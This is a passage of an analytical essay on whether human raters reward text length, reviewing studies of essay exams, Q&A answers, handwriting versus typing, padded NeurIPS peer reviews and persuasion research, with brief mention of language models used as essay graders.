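Helpfulness votes are a less reliable record than exam scores. *The Recipe for the Perfect Review* (Scholz and Dorner, 2013) notes that many reviews never receive a vote. It also criticises earlier researchers, including Mudambi and Schuff, for collecting reviews only of bestselling products, because customers react differently to popular and niche products. Shops may strengthen the pattern if they list the most helpful reviews first, because those reviews get more readers and more votes. Amazon's own advice at the time was to write 75 to 300 words, although Scholz and Dorner could not tell what evidence it was based on.

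Question sites are closer to the task of choosing between chatbot answers, because the person who asks a question also picks the best reply. Adamic, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Knowledge Sharing and Yahoo Answers*, collected a month of activity on Yahoo Answers, with about 8.5 million answers to 1.2 million questions. They drew equal numbers of winning and losing answers from three categories (programming, marriage and wrestling). Length alone identified the winners about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the number of competing answers and the answerer's past record raised accuracy to 73% for programming and 69% for the other two categories.

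One of their examples shows how a longer answer can win on merit. Someone asked how to read a binary file in the programming language C, find its size, and load part of it into memory. One reply named the function that opens the file. The other won with several lines of code that did everything asked. Many of the other longer winners may also have answered more of the question. When the researchers judged a sample of answers themselves, they mostly agreed with the choices of best answer. The 62% also comes from a pool of answers to different questions, so it doesn't measure how often people preferred the longer of two answers to the same question.

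Length seems to matter less when answers are judged on overall quality instead of by the asker's choice. *Predictors of high-quality answers*, a study of 1,600 question-and-answer pairs from the same site, found that quality was only weakly associated with length but strongly associated with completeness, accuracy, reliability and presentation. But a complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one, so the association with completeness may include part of the effect of length.

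### The figures side by side

The table puts the main results on a common scale, with "about" marking estimates. Some estimates are square roots of a shared variance, and those for the Brigham Young exams and the mathematics answers come from published regression results. For Wikipedia and Yahoo Answers, the estimate is double the accuracy, minus one. This formula converts the accuracy of a two-way guess into a correlation if the two groups are the same size and errors are equally common in both.

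| Setting | Time allowed | Sample | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most studies in the 2005 review | Varied | Many separate studies | .50 to .70 |
| SAT essay | 25 minutes | 2,820 essays | .62 |
| Perelman's combined data | 25 minutes | Several data sets | About .63 to .77 |
| Perelman's combined data | 1 hour | Several data sets | About .45 |
| Perelman's combined data | 72 hours | Several data sets | About .32 or less |
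| Psychology coursework, 1,250-word limit | No time limit | 98 essays | About .13 |
| Volokh's law exam | 4 hours | 81 exams | .60 overall, near 0 above the median length |
| Brigham Young law exams, 2001 study | Timed, varied by course | About 2,100 typed exams | About .25 |
| Short algebra answers | Not reported | 7,065 answers | About .2, after allowing for other features |
| Wikipedia featured status, biology | No limit | 360 articles | About .58 |
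| Wikipedia featured status, history | No limit | 400 articles | About .78 |
| Best answers on Yahoo Answers | No limit | Equal numbers of winners and losers in three categories | About .24 |

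## Do longer essays score higher because they are better?

The usual defence of essay scores is that length and quality have the same causes. A student who writes easily produces more text in half an hour and has more attention to spare for the argument. A good argument also takes up space. To test this defence, researchers need information about the students or their essays besides length and scores.

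### Fluent writers produce more

The mental processes involved in writing compete for working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Deane and Quinlan (2010), in *What Automated Analyses of Corpora Can Tell Us About Students' Writing Skills*, suggest that this competition may explain why length and scores correlate so strongly in most timed writing. A student who has to think about spelling or handwriting has less capacity left for finding and organising ideas. Students who write slowly for this reason would produce essays that are both shorter and worse, so length would be a sign of quality even if graders did not reward length itself.

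Many studies of schoolchildren fit this account. *The process-disruption hypothesis* (Rønneberg, Torrance and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 17 results in which handwriting fluency had an average standardised effect of 0.49 on writing quality. Another review found an average effect of 0.53 on how much children wrote and 0.41 on content and structure alone. But most of these studies measured fluency by how fast children could write out the alphabet, which also depends on memory. Children who write it quickly may just be good at schoolwork in general.

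In a stricter test, Rønneberg and colleagues asked 101 Norwegian pupils aged about 12 to type an argumentative essay in 25 minutes, and recorded the time of every keystroke. The pupils also took separate tests of how quickly they could find keys, spell dictated words and type a familiar sentence. The researchers corrected the spelling in the essays before two raters marked them. Pupils who were slow on the separate tests also typed their essays less fluently, but this had almost no effect on content or structure, except that pupils with longer gaps between keystrokes within words developed their themes slightly less well. Norwegian spelling is fairly regular, so slow typing might do more harm in English.

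Powers and Fowles offer another reason for doubt. If a time limit mainly holds back slow writers, they should gain the most from extra time. But in a comparison of essays written in 40 and 60 minutes, self-described slow writers gained no more from the longer limit than self-described fast ones. Self-descriptions are a crude measure of speed, though, and 40 minutes may already be enough for most slow writers.

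Fluency could still explain part of the link between length and score. A slow typist may run out of time before reaching a second argument, and a lower mark is fair if the test is meant to measure how well people write under time pressure. Fleckenstein and colleagues add that people writing in a foreign language have to concentrate on the language, which leaves less attention for content and organisation.

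### An argument needs room

The College Board argues that developing a point of view takes words. In response to the TOEFL prompt about teachers, for example, a student can claim in one sentence that rapport matters more than expert knowledge. Giving a reason, describing a teacher who illustrates it, and answering the objection that a friendly teacher may still teach things that are false could easily take another 150 words.

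A study of primary-school writing that Fleckenstein and colleagues cite gives some support to this argument. Length correlated at .62 with both the overall mark and the content mark, but at only .09 with the mark for grammar and spelling. The longer texts apparently had more content without being more correct. The result also counts against the idea that length impresses readers into raising every mark. Length could still bias the content mark, because judging content leaves more to a reader's discretion than counting spelling mistakes.

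Longer texts also contain more cohesive devices, which are words and phrases such as "however" and "for this reason" that connect one statement to the next. Another study cited by Fleckenstein and colleagues found that these devices raised ratings. But an essay that is twice as long will have about twice as many of them even if its ideas are no better connected, so we can't tell from their number whether readers were responding to better connections or just to more text.

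A recent experiment with language models shows that length and score can be strongly linked even when judges don't reward length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six models marked six sets of answers written by other models. Within a single question, length and score typically had a rank correlation (which compares order, not exact values) of .60 to .74. Yet average scores were almost identical for the three sets with answers of about 230 characters (0.875) and the three with answers of about 520 (0.868). The researchers' explanation is that the longer answers to a given question covered more of the marking criteria, while the wordier models used more characters to cover the same criteria. Human readers giving a quick holistic score may behave differently.

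### Does length just reflect better English?

If length is mainly a sign of ability, it should be closely related to other evidence of ability and add little to that evidence in predicting essay scores. Fleckenstein and colleagues checked both predictions with their 2,389 TOEFL essays, which came from a project that tested 2,722 students at the start and end of a school year.

They first combined their four measures of English ability into a single estimate of each student's proficiency, known as a latent factor. It represents what the four measures have in common, so errors in any one of them affect it less. It was more closely related to students' opinions of their own writing (.73) and their English grades (.67) than to the listening (.51) and reading (.42) tests.

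Proficiency and essay length correlated at .36, so they shared only 13% of their variance. Reasoning ability was almost unrelated to length, with a correlation of .07. Students also wrote slightly less at the end of the school year than at the start, although their English had presumably improved.

The researchers then predicted essay scores in three ways, each time accounting for the student's country, gender and reasoning ability, and when in the school year the student wrote the essay.

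| Information used, besides background | Variation in scores explained |
|---|---|
| English proficiency | 38% |
| Essay length | 40% |
| Both | 62% |

Length alone therefore predicted scores about as well as proficiency alone, and adding length to a prediction that already included proficiency improved it by 24 percentage points. Across all students, an extra 100 words went with about 0.52 more points on the 0-to-5 scale. Among students of equal proficiency, it went with about 0.36 more points. Differences in general English ability thus explain less than a third of the link between length and score.

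Fleckenstein and colleagues say that these results could be evidence of bias, but that length may carry both relevant and irrelevant information. After also running an experiment, they concluded that it makes more sense to treat trained raters' higher scores for longer essays as at least partly appropriate.

### How much would fair raters reward length?

A simple example shows how length could add so much without any bias. Suppose that raters judge quality perfectly and ignore length. Suppose also that quality correlates at .6 with length and at .6 with English proficiency, and that length and proficiency are related only through their links with quality. The correlation between length and proficiency would then be .6 × .6 = .36, the same as in the study. Proficiency alone would explain 36% of the variation in scores, and the two together would explain

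(.6² + .6² − 2 × .6 × .6 × .36) / (1 − .36²) = .53

Length would add 17 points even if raters gave no credit for it, because English proficiency is an imperfect guide to the quality of a single essay and length supplies some of the missing information.

The example is too generous because real raters also make random errors, which weaken the correlation between scores and everything else. Agreement between the two TOEFL raters was .67, where 1 is perfect, which implies that about 80% of the variation in their average marks was consistent. If the observed correlations were still .6, the underlying links with quality would have to be stronger, and length and proficiency should correlate at about .36 / .80 = .45. The actual correlation was lower, which suggests that length and scores have something in common besides English proficiency.

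That could reflect a preference for long essays or a skill that the four measures missed, since none of them required students to think of several arguments and organise them within half an hour. Fleckenstein and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that future studies also test grammar and vocabulary, or writing in the student's first language. A German essay would show whether a student is good at developing an argument, but if its raters also preferred long essays, the control would have the same bias.

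The existing controls may already have this problem. English grades probably depend partly on written work, and Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two studies in which teachers gave longer texts higher grades. If the students' own teachers did the same, adjusting for grades removed some of the bias the researchers were looking for. Statistical control can therefore make a bias look larger or smaller than it is. Here, the controls rule out general English ability as the whole explanation of the link, but bias and unmeasured writing skill both remain possible explanations.

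### A second check from the SAT

The SAT provides another way to compare essay length with ability, because the same students also answered multiple-choice questions about writing. In Kobrin and colleagues' data, word count correlated at .62 with the essay score and .42 with the score for the whole writing section. The section score includes the essay, so the correlation with the multiple-choice part alone is lower still. It would be about .3 if the multiple-choice questions contributed three times as much as the essay to differences in the section score.

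The essay score correlated at .73 with the section score. If length were related to the section score only through the essay score, their correlation would be .62 × .73 = .45, slightly above the actual .42. So among students with the same essay score, those who wrote more did no better on the multiple-choice questions, and perhaps slightly worse.

One short essay is an imperfect measure of writing ability, so if length were another sign of that ability, it should provide some information beyond the essay score about how students would do on the multiple-choice questions. It didn't, which suggests that readers had already given length at least as much credit as it deserved as a sign of general writing ability. But multiple-choice questions don't require anyone to compose an argument. If long essays reflect skill at composing quickly, and the essay is supposed to test that skill, the same pattern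 would appear even if readers were unbiased. Both explanations also apply to Volokh's law exam, where essay length was only weakly related to the multiple-choice score.

### Using language models to hold quality constant

Grades and multiple-choice tests measure the student rather than the particular essay being marked. A control based on the essay itself would avoid this problem. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, had 18 language models score 1,000 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, using the same rubric as the human raters. The essays came from ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays scored from 1 to 6.

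Human scores had a rank correlation of .73 with essay length. The average human score rose from 1.88 among the shortest fifth of the essays to 4.07 among the longest fifth. The typical model's scores had a correlation of only .42 with length. When Rangel and Davalos controlled for the typical model's scores, the correlation between length and human scores fell only from .73 to .64.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar correlation of .71 between length and human scores on the same collection, and attributes the gap between people and models to a human tendency to confuse length with quality. That explanation assumes the models are the better judges. In Rangel and Davalos's data, the typical model's scores correlated at only .53 with the human scores, and 97% of the models' marks fell between 2 and 4, compared with 85% of the human raters' marks.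 If the best essays are also the longest, a model that gives a 4 to essays that deserve a 6 will seem less influenced by length.

The earlier calculation applies here too. If the human scores measured quality perfectly and the models made errors unrelated to length, model scores would correlate with length at about .73 × .53 = .39, close to the actual .42. So the weak agreement between models and people is enough to explain why model scores correlate less with length, without any human bias. More accurate models would make a better control. On the first 50 essays, the best commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with the human scores about as well as human raters agree with each other, but 50 essays are too few for a precise estimate.

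### Do stock phrases raise scores?

Another approach is to look for words that clearly add length without content. Some students memorise sentences that fit almost any topic, with wording such as "The argument states that" and "there are some logical mistakes in it". ETS researchers call this shell language. A student can learn a framework of these sentences before the test and fill in a few words about the topic on the day. If readers reward length for its own sake, essays with a lot of shell language should score higher than their content deserves.

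*Identifying High-Level Organizational Elements in Argumentative Discourse* (Madnani, Heilman and colleagues, 2012) describes how software can find these phrases. Experienced essay scorers marked the shell in 170 essays on 57 topics from a graduate admission test. The researchers then looked for sequences of up to nine words that recurred across at least half of the topics, since a phrase that fits so many topics probably has little to do with any one of them. They used these sequences to write 25 patterns. One pattern matches both "I totally agree with the author" and "I will strongly disagree with the speaker".

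They combined the patterns with a statistical model that estimates how likely each word is to be shell, based on the surrounding words and on how common the word is in test essays compared with general English. Words such as "claims" and "conclude" appear often in persuasive essays on every topic but less often elsewhere. On 50 new essays, the software found 67% of the words that an expert had marked as shell, and 56% of the words it flagged were ones the expert had marked. A second human annotator did somewhat better, at 80% and 69%. Even people disagree about which words are shell, partly because a sentence that introduces an example also helps the reader follow the argument.

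In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) ran a shell detector on more than 200,000 GRE essays. They compared its results with the judgments of two scoring experts and concluded that it worked well. They then used it to choose essays for a second marking. The original scores were higher overall than the new ones. If shell had misled the original readers, the difference between the two scores should have been related to the presence of shell, but the researchers found no evidence that it was.

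Comments from GRE raters suggest why the phrases might not help. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) investigated why the average scores given by ETS's scoring software and its human raters differed for some groups of test-takers. According to extracts quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, the raters said they were trained to treat shell neutrally and look for original ideas beyond it. They often saw it in essays by test-takers from China, and recognised it by its generic statements, repeated sentence patterns and the loss of cohesion after the first few memorised sentences. They didn't regard it as bad writing in itself, and said that some students used it to structure their own ideas well.

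Ramineni and Williamson also concluded that the raters seemed to apply conditional rules instead of adding up credit for separate features. For example, a rater who won't give a high mark without original ideas has no reason to raise the score when a student adds another stock sentence.

These findings are good evidence that raters don't give credit for every extra word, but weaker evidence against a subtler preference for long essays. If both sets of readers shared that preference, comparing the original and new scores would not reveal it. Shell is also the easiest kind of padding to recognise, because raters see the same phrases in essay after essay. They may find it harder to notice when a student repeats a point in different words, or adds a second example that supports the argument no better than the first.

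## What happens when the length changes and the content does not?

Researchers can remove students' ability from the comparison by controlling the texts. Some have printed the same words to fill more of the page. Others have compared essays that experts had marked equally, or added padding to essays. Their results seem to conflict, partly because these methods test different things.

### The same words in more space

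Experiments that change only how a text looks go back at least to 1927. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) describes one from that year in which teachers marked four average compositions by high-school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, the teachers marked them again with the good and poor handwriting swapped. The more legible papers scored nine points higher than less legible papers of similar quality.

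*Will They Think Less of My Handwritten Essay* (Powers, Fowles and colleagues, 1994) found that essays scored lower when typed than when handwritten, even though typed essays are the neatest of all. As Education Week (1994) describes the study, 32 people taking a pilot test for prospective teachers each wrote one essay by hand and another on a computer. Typists then copied the handwritten essays into a word processor, and transcribers copied the typed ones out by hand, keeping every error. Trained readers who didn't know the purpose of the study scored all the versions. Typing up a handwritten essay lowered its average score significantly, while copying out a typed essay by hand raised its score slightly.

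One possible reason was length. Type is more compact than handwriting, so the same essay looks shorter and may seem to reflect less effort. The researchers also suggested that readers may expect typed work to be more polished, feel closer to a writer whose handwriting they can see, or give the writer the benefit of the doubt when a handwritten word is hard to read.

To test the first explanation, Powers and colleagues double-spaced the typed essays and repeated the experiment with new readers. They also told these readers about the gap and asked them to judge both kinds of essay by the same standard. In a research report with the same title, Farnum, Fowles and colleagues (1992) reported that the gap shrank by about 25%. Because the researchers had changed both the spacing and the instructions, either could have reduced the gap.

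Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, changed the spacing without the warning. They took 172 handwritten essays by students in grades 4, 8 and 10 from a suburb of Boston and typed them up, errors included. Besides the handwritten original, each essay had a single-spaced version in 12-point type and a double-spaced version in 14-point type that looked considerably longer. Six raters, nearly all of them teachers, marked the essays from each grade level. Every rater marked essays in all three formats but never saw the same essay twice. Two raters marked each version for topic development and use of standard English, and their combined marks ranged from 4 to 20.

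| Grade | Essays | Handwritten | Typed, single-spaced | Typed, double-spaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 60 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 60 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

Handwritten essays scored well above both typed versions in every grade. The double-spaced versions scored slightly higher in grades 4 and 8 and lower in grade 10, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Averaged over all 172 essays, they scored about 0.2 points lower. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of roughly 0.6 points, so double spacing is unlikely to raise scores by more than about half a point. Russell and Tao suggested that the warning to readers, not the spacing, had reduced the gap in the earlier experiment.

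Their evidence suggests that errors better explain the handwriting advantage. They asked two other readers to mark every mistake they noticed in 30 of the grade 8 essays, with each reader seeing half of them typed and half handwritten. The readers marked an average of 8.2 spelling errors per essay in the typed versions and 4.7 in the handwritten versions of the same essays. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in the typed versions. A 1969 experiment by Marshall and Powers fits this explanation, since typed answers without mistakes scored nearly as high as neatly handwritten ones, but typed answers with spelling or grammar errors scored below even answers in poor handwriting.

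Another possible cause is the copying itself. In *A Comparison of Word-Processed and Handwritten Essays from a Standardized Writing Assessment*, Wolfe, Bolton and Feltovich found that transcribed papers scored lower than originals, whether the students had composed them by hand or on a computer. Powers and colleagues, however, saw scores rise slightly when typed essays were copied out by hand. Copying may also have affected Russell and Tao's comparison of handwriting with type, because all their typed essays were copies. It doesn't affect their comparison of single with double spacing, because both versions were copies.

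However, double spacing may have changed more than the apparent length. Nearly all the raters said that their own students wrote rough drafts by hand and final drafts on a computer, and most final drafts came in double-spaced. Raters may therefore have treated the double-spaced essays as final drafts and judged them more strictly, which could have hidden a small preference for essays that looked longer. All but two raters also found double-spaced text easier to read, though, which would presumably have helped its scores. In a second study by Russell and Tao (2004), *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, typed essays in a 14-point font that imitated handwriting scored as high as handwritten ones, so appearance may have some effect. The font was both larger and less formal than the ordinary type, but larger type hadn't helped in the first study.

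The spacing result also bears on the SAT, where essays that reached the second page scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than essays of equal word count that did not. Russell and Tao's double-spaced essays must often have needed an extra page too, since one rater preferred single spacing because most single-spaced essays fitted on one page. Yet in their data, the largest plausible benefit from double spacing is about 0.15 standard deviations. This makes it less likely that a second page in itself impressed SAT readers, and more likely that counting errors or very short essays produced some of the gap. But large handwriting is harder to discount than double spacing, which a teacher can easily see and allow for.

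Few other experiments have tested apparent length. Graham and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on the effects of handwriting, spelling, grammar and typing, but they didn't treat apparent length as a separate factor, and they combined the results for single- and double-spaced text. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on Essay Scores* (1997), Powers and Farnum again found a slight advantage for handwriting, and no difference between essays marked on a screen and on paper.

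Even a clear result for spacing would answer only part of the question, because a reader may ignore how much paper an essay fills and still be impressed by the number of sentences in it.

### Real essays with the same expert mark

Fleckenstein and colleagues compared essays that actually differed in length. They took the TOEFL essays that both ETS raters had given the same mark of 2, 3 or 4, and removed a few of extreme length. They divided the remaining 1,308 into short (up to 261 words), medium (262 to 318) and long (319 or more). They chose five essays for each of the nine combinations of mark and length, keeping word counts similar across marks within each length group.

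The raters were 84 trainee teachers at a university in northern Germany. Their average age was 23, and none had marked such essays before. Each rated nine essays, one from each combination, using the same 0-to-5 rubric as the experts. They had 15 minutes to look through all nine before giving any marks.

The trainees largely agreed with the experts about which essays were better. But the experts gave the short and long essays the same average score, while the trainees gave the short ones an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70.

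| Expert mark | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

This apparent dislike of long essays could have another cause. Suppose the experts were biased and added 0.5 points to the mark of a medium essay and 1.0 to that of a long one. A short, a medium and a long essay that all got an expert mark of 3 would then differ in quality.

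| Essay | Expert mark | Bonus for length | Mark without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Medium | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Long | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The short essay got no length bonus, so it had to be better in other ways to reach a 3. Trainees who ignored length would give the short, medium and long essays 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and so appear to prefer short ones. They would still appear to do so if they shared the experts' bias to a lesser degree. If they added 0.3 for each step up in length, for example, they would give 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The gap between short and long would be 0.4, almost the same as the 0.41 that Fleckenstein and colleagues found.

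In general, the gap between short and long essays with the same expert mark is

(experts' bonus − trainees' bonus) × difference in length

with each bonus in points per unit of length. The experiment therefore measures how much more credit the experts gave for length than the trainees did. It can't show how much either group gave, or how much would have been fair.

The main TOEFL data suggest that expert bias could be large enough to explain the gap. Among students of equal English proficiency, essays scored 0.36 points higher for every extra 100 words. If that difference was entirely bias and the trainees ignored length, the long essays would have to be about 114 words longer than the short ones to produce a gap of 0.41. That is plausible, since the longest short essay had 261 words and the shortest long one had 319. But unbiased experts and trainees who disliked long essays could produce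 the same gap.

The experts and trainees may differ more in how they treated length than 0.41 points suggests, because the experts' marks contain random errors. The experts gave a 2 to only 15 of the 437 long essays, compared with 147 of the 429 short ones. A mark that is unusual for an essay's length is more likely to be partly a mistake, so some of the long essays with a 2 probably deserved a 3, and some of the short essays with a 4 probably deserved a 3. If neither the experts nor the trainees had been biased, the trainees should therefore have given the long essays slightly higher marks than the short ones, but they gave them lower marks.

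The gap between short and long essays was 0.84 points for the weakest essays but only 0.19 for the others. A fixed bonus for each extra word doesn't fit this pattern across the three marks, because it would produce the same gap at every level of quality. Length may have mainly raised the experts' opinion of weak essays, or the trainees may have been especially hard on long essays full of mistakes. Fleckenstein and colleagues favour the second explanation, suggesting that trainee language teachers see writing in a foreign language largely as a matter of avoiding errors.

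The selection of essays may also have affected the results. With only five essays in each combination, one or two odd ones could shift an average noticeably, and adding raters would not fix this. The trainees also saw an unusual mixture. A third of their weak essays were long and a third of their strong ones were short, whereas in the full set the proportions were 8% and 6%. Someone who has just looked through nine such essays has good reason to think length is a poor guide to quality.

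Fleckenstein and colleagues thought it implausible that inexperienced trainees were less biased than highly trained experts, and concluded that the trainees probably undervalued length. That is a reasonable view of who judges better overall, but the experiment doesn't test it. Experience could improve someone's judgment of writing and still teach them to expect good essays to be long. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons of experienced and novice raters in which length correlated slightly more strongly with holistic scores for the experienced raters.

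### Teachers who grade short and long texts

In experiments that did not match the texts on expert marks, teachers have favoured longer texts. Fleckenstein and colleagues knew of only two such experiments. In one, Birkel and Birkel (2002) had 88 teachers each grade four texts by fourth-graders, without a marking scheme. The texts were short, medium or long and had few or many spelling mistakes. Both length and spelling affected the grades.

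Varying length and spelling separately is useful because children who write more may also spell better. Holding content constant is harder, because a ten-year-old's longer text normally has more events or more detail, and a teacher could fairly give credit for those. The result therefore shows that teachers without a rubric reward longer texts, but not how much of the reward is bias.

Birkel and Birkel's finding may be consistent with the lower marks that the German trainees gave to long essays. Birkel and Birkel's teachers could give credit for anything that came with extra length, whereas Fleckenstein and colleagues chose essays using expert marks that already included any credit for length. The same group of raters could therefore favour longer texts in the first study and shorter ones in the second without changing how they judge.

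In *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes*, Nikmard and Tavassoli (2023) asked 12 learners of English to write three argumentative essays each, one of 200 words in 30 minutes, one of 250 words in 40 minutes and one of 300 words in 50 minutes. Three experienced raters marked the essays and explained their marks aloud. The researchers found no significant differences in the raters' reasoning across the three lengths and concluded that test developers needn't worry about length.

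That conclusion goes too far. The three essays were on different topics, so the content changed along with the length, and the lengths differed by at most 100 words. A rater who knows that a task asks for 200 words also has no reason to mark down an essay for stopping there. What raters say about their marks is weak evidence about bias, because length can influence people without their noticing or mentioning it. For example, none of Russell and Tao's raters initially reported applying different standards to typed and handwritten essays.

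### Padding a text with empty words

The most direct test of length bias comes from peer review rather than essay grading. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference receive written reviews from other researchers, and more senior meta-reviewers use these reviews to help decide which papers to accept. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, that tested whether padding a review made it seem better.

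The researchers chose ten papers and picked one review of each at random. Then they wrote a longer version of each review by hand, trying not to improve it. They turned section headings into introductory sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, and copied material from the paper's own abstract. They also restated in prose the ratings the reviewer had already given by ticking boxes. In one review, the opening words of a criticism, "Training efficiency", became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

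The judges were 458 people who had reviewed or meta-reviewed other papers at the conference. The researchers assigned each judge one of the ten papers in their field and randomly showed them either the original review or the padded one. The judges could read the paper but had not seen its reviews before, and nobody told them that the study was about length. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7.

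The original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29, a gain of 0.56 points. Goldberg and colleagues also estimated the probability that a padded review scores higher than its original. No judge compared the two versions side by side, so the researchers paired every rating of a padded review with every rating of its original. About 23 judges rated each version, which gave more than 500 pairs for each paper. A pair counted as 1 if the padded version had the higher rating, as half if the ratings were equal, and as 0 otherwise. The average was .64, with a 95% confidence interval of .60 to .69, compared with the .50 expected if padding had made no difference.

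The 64% figure counts each tie as half, so the padded version may have been rated higher in fewer than 64% of pairs. If 30% of the pairs were ties, for instance, it would have been rated higher in 49% and lower in 21% (.49 + .30/2 = .64). If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a probability of .64 means that padding raised them by about half a standard deviation.

Meta-reviewers evaluate reviews as part of their job, but padding still raised their ratings by 0.39 points, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers. There were only 124 meta-reviewers, so the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

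### Was the padding really empty?

The judges also rated four qualities on a five-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Padding raised the rating for coverage of the required aspects by 0.83 points, far more than for constructive feedback (0.37), support for the reviewer's claims (0.31) or understanding of the paper (0.25). All four gains were statistically significant.

Some of the gain in coverage may have been fair. The questionnaire defined good coverage partly as adequate comment on a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution. One original review had only ratings for these, at the end, while the padded version added a sentence saying all three were good. That sentence contained no new information, but a judge who took the definition literally could count it as a comment. The extra material from the abstract may also have helped judges follow a review of a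 paper they didn't know well.

These explanations work less well for constructive feedback, because the padding added no suggestions for improving the paper. The gain in that score is smaller, but it is better evidence of bias. However, judges who thought a review covered more ground may also have rated its other qualities more generously, so the four gains are not independent evidence.

In other respects, the padding should have lowered the ratings. Authors and meta-reviewers gain nothing from rereading the paper's abstract inside a review, and they have to find the same few criticisms in nearly three times as much text. A fair judge might therefore have preferred the original review. If so, the true bias is larger than the measured gain in ratings.

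The rating scale may have encouraged the judges to pay attention to length, because its description of the lowest score gave "a short and dismissive review" as an example. The judges were also volunteers who knew that they were in a study and that their ratings affected no one. They might have read more carefully if a prize or a promotion had depended on the result. All the evidence comes from ten reviews, although random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the judges explain the gain.

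### How much of the essay link could such a bias explain?

In the trial, empty words raised scores, but only modestly for such a large change in length. On the SAT, an extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points out of 12. At that rate, an extra 487 words would correspond to more than six points, or about 3.7 standard deviations. Padding a NeurIPS review by the same amount raised its score by about half a standard deviation.

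Extra words probably count for less once a text is already long, so it's fairer to compare proportional increases. The standard deviation of SAT essay length was 28% of the average. Going from 268 words to 755 takes about four successive increases of 28%, so each would raise the score by about 0.12 standard deviations. On the SAT, the same difference in length went with a score 0.62 standard deviations higher. If SAT readers had the same bias as the NeurIPS judges, it would account for about a fifth of the link between length and scores.

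The NeurIPS trial is a rough guide at best to how SAT readers graded. Their rubric, anchor papers and training might have made them less susceptible to length, but they also spent only two or three minutes on an essay. Students' extra words are also rarely as empty as a copied abstract, and the bias towards less obvious padding could be larger than the trial suggests.

The trial seems to conflict with the GRE study by Bejar and colleagues, who found no sign that memorised stock phrases misled readers. But GRE readers know those phrases well, whereas a NeurIPS judge saw only one version of a review and could not tell that someone had padded it. The padding also repeated details of the paper under review, which makes it harder to recognise than a sentence that would fit any topic.

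Double spacing changes the size of the text on the page but gives the reader nothing more to read, while a padded review appears to discuss more of the paper. The results for padding and double spacing are therefore compatible if readers respond mainly to how much a text seems to contain. Kobrin and colleagues proposed an SAT experiment that would test this on trained essay readers, using essays with the same examples at different lengths. The NeurIPS trial used nearly that design, but its readers were researchers with no training in a common scoring standard.

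## Why would trained readers reward length?

Padding raised the ratings of conference reviews in the NeurIPS trial, but the trial couldn't show why. One explanation is that people take quantity as a sign of quality when quality is hard to judge. Psychologists have tested this fairly directly, though not on essay graders. The evidence is less direct for three other possible explanations: a good impression of one feature may spread to others, training may teach readers to expect good essays to be long, or readers may read too fast.

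### Quantity as a mental shortcut

Judging an argument takes effort. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) distinguish two ways a message can change someone's mind. On the central route, readers judge the arguments on their merits. On the peripheral route, they rely on a simple cue, such as the writer's expertise or the number of arguments. The theory predicts that cues matter more when readers are less motivated to think, or less able to because they are distracted or know little about the subject.

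Petty and Cacioppo tested this in 1984. Catapano's *15 reasons you should read this article!* describes the experiment, in which undergraduates read an editorial promoting a campus policy. The researchers varied whether it gave three or nine arguments, whether the arguments were strong or weak, and how involved the students were in the issue. Students with little involvement found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. Highly involved students found nine arguments more persuasive than three when the arguments were strong, but less persuasive when they were weak. The first group seems to have relied on the number of arguments, and the second on their quality.

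Not every experiment shows this pattern. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, students read three or nine arguments of moderate quality, and the experimenters raised some students' involvement by letting them vote on their final examination questions. The number of arguments made no significant difference in either group. Talk of an examination may have made everyone read carefully, which would be compatible with the theory. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), students who expected a later discussion of the topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. These students had the most reason to read carefully, and six arguments may have given them more good reasons to change their minds. Experiments that vary the number of arguments therefore can't cleanly distinguish readers who take a shortcut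 from readers who respond fairly to content.

*Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Preisler, 1985) came closer to isolating length by keeping the number of arguments at three and varying only their length. The researchers first asked 120 psychology students to list facts about the environment's protection and what they had done to protect it, as a rough measure of how much they knew. A week or two later, the students read an invented interview in which a biology graduate student explained why he did not strongly favour protection. The long arguments averaged about 160 words and the short ones about 77. The long ones had more detail, but pilot readers had rated both versions about equally strong.

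The students then gave their own opinions on a 15-point scale, on which a higher number means that they had moved closer to the interviewee's position. These are averages across the versions of the interview:

| Knowledge listed | Long arguments | Short arguments | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
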